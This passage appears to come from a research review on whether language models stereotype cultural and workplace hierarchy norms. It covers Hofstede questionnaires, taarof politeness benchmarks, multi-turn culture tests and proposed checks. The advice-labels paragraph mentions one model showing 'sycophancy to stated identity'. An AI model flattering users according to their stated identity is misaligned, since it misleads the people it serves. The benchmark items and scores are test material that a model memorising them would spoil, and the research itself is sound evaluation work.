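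| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. In four of those five, the homogenisation rate with a profile was well above 50%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gain accuracy by replacing individuals with the prototype of their group.

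However, a model that guesses well from a profile alone should get a high rate. Suppose three people in a group answer a question with 1, 3 and 5. Someone who knows only their group does best to guess 3 for each of them, with an average error of 1.33. Picking one of the three answers at random each time gives an average error of 1.78. Someone who always made the best guess would be nearer the centre than almost everyone and score close to 100%. The profile also contains no evidence about the individual's values for the model to disregard, so by the researchers' definition this condition can't show stereotyping. A low rate can also come from random answers, which is how the researchers explain the 28% for Llama-3.1-8B.

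Another measure gives stronger evidence of stereotyping. In five of the seven models, the answers for different groups were further apart than the real groups' answers. Guessing the true centre of each group would not widen these gaps. The models exaggerated the differences, as people do when they think of the old as very traditional and the young as very liberal.

Homogenisation fell in every model when a conversation replaced the profile, and for GPT-5.1 it fell by 48 points. But GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 also became less accurate than they had been with no information at all. Their answers were less typical of the group but no closer to the person's own, so the fall in homogenisation doesn't show that these two models met the criterion. A conversation can reveal things about a person that a list of attributes can't, but GPT-5 had written the user's side of each conversation from the profile.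 One likely reason for the lower accuracy is that it invented personal details that may not fit the real respondent.

The researchers also tried 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Of the four models tested, three again moved away from the group's centre, but this check measured only the distance from the centre, not the fit to the person. A direct test would give the model a profile that suggests one answer and a true statement by the same person that suggests another.

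### Questionnaires for an average person

For hierarchy in particular, several researchers have given models Hofstede's questionnaire on national values. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave it to eight models, 50 times for each of seven prompts. One prompt named no country. The other six used cultural prompting, which means telling the model which culture it belongs to, as in "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question."

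The power-distance score comes from four of the 24 questions:

power distance = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + 16.6

Each m is the average answer to one question. Two questions ask respondents how important it is that their boss consults them (m07) and is someone they can respect (m02). The third (m20) asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). The last (m23) asks whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses. If the average answer about fear rises from "sometimes" to "usually", the score rises by 25 points.

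The constant 16.6 puts the middle of the models' range at 50, so a single score means little, but the constant cancels out when one country's score is subtracted from another's. The table's scores for people are Hofstede's, as listed in *Cultural Adaptability of Multilingual Large Language Models* by Gao, Shimizu and colleagues.

| | No country | United States | Japan | China | Japan minus United States |
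|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 40 | 54 | 80 | +14 |
| GPT-5 | 14.1 | 10.0 | 84.0 | 87.7 | +74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66.6 | 41.6 | 101.6 | 101.6 | +60.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.1 | 33.6 | 89.0 | 101.6 | +55.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.1 | 25.6 | 47.4 | 36.5 | +21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.1 | 42.1 | 63.6 | 67.3 | +21.5 |
| GPT-4 | 58.0 | 51.9 | 48.7 | 52.3 | −3.2 |

Across all six of Hofstede's dimensions, cultural prompting brought seven of the eight models closer to the countries they were meant to represent. Luther and Brown write that the power-distance answers matched real surveys well, with lower scores for democracies. But in the table, GPT-5 scored Japan 74 points above the United States on power distance, more than five times the difference found in surveys of people. It also gave Japan, a democracy, almost the same score as China, although Hofstede's scores for the two are 26 points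 apart, so it seems to have applied one image of East Asia to both.

Even a model with perfect scores could be stereotyping. Suppose half the employees in a country say that subordinates are "seldom" afraid to contradict the boss (2) and half say "usually" (4). A model that answers "sometimes" (3) all 50 times matches the national average exactly but matches no employee's answer. The prompt asks for an average person, so the model has followed its instructions, but the result can't show whether the model captures differences between offices.

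Llama 3.1 appears to have done something like this. Six of its seven power-distance scores are exactly what it would get by answering these four questions the same way in all 50 surveys, although Luther and Brown set the models to vary their answers as much as possible.

A model can also match a population's answers by chance. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models' answers with real survey answers and found that none matched best with the population most closely associated with its country of origin. The study attributes the pattern of matches to how the answers happened to be distributed, rather than to cultural competence.

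*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), a companion study of six models by the same two researchers, compared the effects of adding a country label to the prompt and changing its language. Naming China in an English questionnaire brought the models' scores 29.8% closer to China's, compared with 15.2% for translating the questionnaire into Chinese. Language had the larger effect for the United States. Switching from Chinese to English brought the scores 24.6% closer, while naming the country brought them only 1.5% closer in Chinese and moved them slightly further away in English. Jeripity Venkata, who found a strong label effect in advice, describes one model's pattern as "sycophancy to stated identity". A strong label effect is a reason to worry about stereotyping, but neither study gave a model anything to weigh against the label.

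Gao and colleagues tested models in situations closer to office life. They wrote six Japanese workplace scenes, one for each of Hofstede's dimensions, had five models continue each scene 50 times, and used software to classify the tone of the replies. For the scene about advice on seniority, they counted a positive tone as respect for authority. This is a weak measure, because a reply can have a positive tone even if the employee in it ignores the advice. The researchers acknowledge that the measure may miss nuances and that Japanese workplace culture varies by industry, region and company size, which a single national score leaves out.

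### Reciting a country's values

A model's explanations can reveal more than its scores. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) asked four fairly small models to play people of 110 nationalities and say what emotion they would feel in thousands of real events that people had described in an international survey. The models assigned shame more often to people from Asia and the Pacific, and fear and joy more often to Africans.

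One event was a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house. Playing a Chinese person, Llama 3.2 3B chose shame, citing "harmony and respect for elders" and Confucian family values, although the scene contains no elders. Kamruzzaman and colleagues describe such answers as reciting textbook values. Playing an American, the model chose anxiety and cited the argument's possible effect on the relationship, which does concern the two people in the scene.

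A textbook value can be a real one, and a Chinese spouse might well feel ashamed of such an argument. Another test therefore compared the models' answers with those of respondents from the same country, using a choice of seven emotions. When Chinese respondents had reported shame, the models chose it 34% of the time, compared with 65% for respondents from Malawi and 20% for Americans. The models therefore usually failed to recognise shame in a country from the region to which they most readily attributed it. The two tests used different answer formats, and the survey had asked people to recall events for each emotion, so the descriptions are not a typical sample of daily life. Still, a model that associates a country with shame cannot necessarily identify what its people are ashamed of.

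A model could explain a soft email to a boss by saying "In Japan, harmony is important", but that would fit any email by any Japanese employee. A reason such as "She changed the plan the last time I spoke to her alone" is better evidence of understanding because it fits only this email. A model can also produce a plausible reason that had no effect on its answer, so researchers should remove the fact from the prompt, run it again and check whether the answer changes.

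### Polite answers that break the norm

The opposite fault is to miss a norm that does apply. In the Iranian ritual politeness called *taarof*, people often refuse an offer before accepting it, insist on paying, and play down compliments. If a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. Replying "That's very kind, thank you so much!" is polite but wrong, because it accepts the offer.

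*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses 450 short scenes to test whether models can tell when taarof is appropriate. Taarof is expected in 70% of the scenes and out of place in the rest. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation, and agreed with human judgements in 94% of a sample of 50.

| Who answered | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
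|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and a version of Llama trained further on Persian text. They did about as well as people with no Iranian background. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what an Iranian would expect. General politeness is therefore a poor guide to whether a reply suits its recipients.

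Two further results suggest that the models had learned more about taarof than they applied. Translating the scenes into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's by 33 points. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English version made almost no difference to GPT-4o, Claude or DeepSeek, so the country label had hardly influenced them. In the questionnaires, however, naming a country could change a model's answers a great deal. A model can evidently give the label too much weight when asked to represent a country and too little when it has to act in a scene set there.

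The models then relied partly on gender. In 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in gender, GPT-4o was right 43.6% of the time with a woman and 30.9% with a man, and Claude 46.4% and 32.7%. In one scene, a woman offers to pay for dinner and the model, playing her friend, should insist on paying. GPT-4o insisted, but on the grounds that it was "customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal", although nothing in the prompt indicated that the friend was a man. The scoring counted such answers as correct, so part of the models' success with women came from a stereotype that led to the expected behaviour. Gohari Sadr and colleagues note that Iranians may use more taarof with women, but the expected behaviour in these scenes was the same for both genders. Some of the non-Iranian participants also gave gender-based reasons.

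The benchmark also includes differences of rank. An employee whose boss offers him a coffee should decline at first, while a chief executive whose employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting should accept it. These cases differ in the offer as well as in rank, because the tea is special and meant for everyone, while the coffee is ordinary. A pair of cases with the same drink and the roles reversed would show whether a model adjusts to rank within Iranian manners or has only learned that Iranians refuse things.

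Llama 3 8B's score on scenes that call for taarof rose from 37.2% to 57.6% when it was given 12 examples, and to 79.5% after training on pairs of good and bad replies. In one scene, the model plays a student whose professor offers him the better chair. Before training it thanked the professor and sat down, and afterwards it said "You should sit first." Its score on scenes where taarof is out of place also rose, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so it did not simply learn to refuse everything. But that rise was only from 17 to 19 scenes out of 27, which is enough to show that the model got no worse on these scenes but not that it improved.

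The answers counted as correct are themselves generalisations. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026), which includes taarof in a wider test, begins by stating that a Persian guest who is offered food will refuse, then refuse again. Yet native speakers departed from the expected answer in almost one scene in five. A model that scored 100% would follow the custom more strictly than Iranians do, and a model that recommended taarof to an Iranian employee whose boss finds it tiresome would be stereotyping.

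### Newer tests with richer scenes

Two benchmarks from 2026 convey more of the information through the situation. In *CultureConverse*, a simulated user asks for help over several turns, for example with negotiating a hotel's terms for a wedding tea ceremony. The assistant has to work out the relevant customs from the conversation alone, while a judge has a hidden list of taboos. The scenes cover ten regions of East and Southeast Asia and seven areas of life, including hierarchy.

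Of 18 models, GPT-5 mini gave the best help overall (4.28 out of 5). GPT-5.4 avoided every hidden taboo most often, in 91.0% of conversations, compared with an average of 81.2%. GPT-5 mini also played the user and judged the conversations. Its ratings were within one point of the consensus of 42 annotators from the regions concerned 90.1% of the time.

*CultureConverse* divides the regions into 58 identities, so a Chinese Malaysian family and an Indian Muslim one have different customs. These labels are much more specific than country labels, but the hidden taboos still come from material about the user's group, and no user in the test rejects their group's customs. A model could therefore do well by correctly guessing the user's community and applying its norms to everyone in it. The researchers warn that explicit identity labels risk turning varied communities into "monolithic stereotypes".

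Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRiL*, tested 12 models on 2,196 Chinese scenes, 447 of them about role and power. One task tests whether the model can analyse the scene by identifying what people hint at, what they want and where their interests conflict. A separate task tests whether it can write the next reply. Each scene has its own list of points to award and deduct, and other readings can score well if details in the scene support them. Knowing only that Chinese people are often indirect would earn little, because the model has to work out what the particular person in the scene is hinting at.

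The models averaged 69.5 out of 100 for analysis and 27.2 for their replies on the scenes about role and power. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the scoring rules for replies include nearly twice as many possible deductions per available point. A better comparison is with four Chinese adults who did both tasks on 110 of the scenes. They scored lower than the models on analysis and higher on replies.

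One scene shows the difference well. A former roommate asks whether it is worth giving up a job at 30 to study abroad, then tries to save face by adding that a friend is thinking about it and that it has nothing to do with him. GPT-5.1's analysis correctly noted that he was probably talking about himself, and scored 100. Its reply exposed him by joking that he sounded as if he were the friend, and scored 0.

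Giving the models their own analysis before they replied raised GPT-5.1's score from 37.7 to 45.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 42.9 to 47.3, averaged over all kinds of scene. An analysis written by the researchers raised the scores to 48.7 and 52.9. The weakness is therefore partly a failure to use an understanding that the models can produce when asked, but some of it remains even when they are given a good analysis. A test that only asks a model to explain an office's hierarchy would therefore overestimate how well it replies to the boss. Replies in scenes involving power scored almost exactly the average for all scenes (27.3), so power was not a special weakness.

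### Four checks

None of these experiments tests a model with a country label that directly conflicts with evidence about one office. The survey case can do this, and four checks together would distinguish between a stereotype, an accurate generalisation and an understanding of the case.

| Check | Stereotype | Accurate average only | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the boss contradicts the label | Advice stays the same | Advice stays the same | Advice changes |
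| Many different offices in one country | Nearly identical replies | Nearly identical replies, suited to a typical office | Replies vary with the offices |
| A trainee replaces the boss, same country | Often equally soft to both | Softer to the boss by the usual amount | Softer to the boss where this office calls for it |
| People from the country rate the replies | A caricature | Good for typical offices, bad for unusual ones | Good for both |

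For the first check, the prompt should describe what the boss did and leave the model to draw the conclusion. "Last month she thanked two juniors who contradicted her in a meeting" gives the model evidence, whereas "She likes open disagreement" is almost an instruction. The researcher would add the sentence about thanking the juniors to one version of the prompt set in Osaka and one set in Rotterdam. Two other versions, one for each city, would say instead that she had removed the juniors from the project. A further version should include an irrelevant fact, such as that she has moved to a new flat. If that also makes the advice for Osaka blunter, the model is reacting to any extra detail rather than to the evidence.

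Varied answers are weak evidence that a model grasps the situation, as the low homogenisation rate of Llama-3.1-8B shows. A researcher can always get more variety by making a model's output more random. The prompts should describe offices that differ in age, size and habits, including the three workplaces above, and the model's replies should differ between offices in the same direction as those of employees who read the same descriptions. If employees disagree about one office, a good model should treat the choice there as open.

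The grid of minimal pairs makes it possible to change rank while keeping the label fixed, and the Seoul start-up is the most interesting case. Everyone there goes by a first name and has no title, so the prompt can indicate rank only by stating who sets whose salary. A model that writes the same way to the founder and the newest employee has treated the lack of titles as a lack of hierarchy, unless it is elaborately respectful to both, in which case it is responding to the word "Seoul".

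Ratings by insiders matter because models tend to share their mistakes. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) compared how three models describe nine countries with what residents say is important in their own culture. The errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku were almost the same, with correlations above 0.97. The descriptions by GPT-4o and Claude matched residents' answers less closely the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States. Some of the similarity between the models' errors may come from the method, since a model's long description covers many topics while a resident's short answer names two or three. But if models do share a caricature of Japan, an LLM judge may approve of an email because it contains that caricature.

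People have stereotypes about their own country too, and someone who has only worked in a Japanese bank may be wrong about a Japanese games studio. The raters should include people who have worked in the kind of office the prompt describes. They should read the description of the office before judging whether the email suits the boss described, because asking them "Is this how Japanese people write to a superior?" would favour emails that fit the stereotype.
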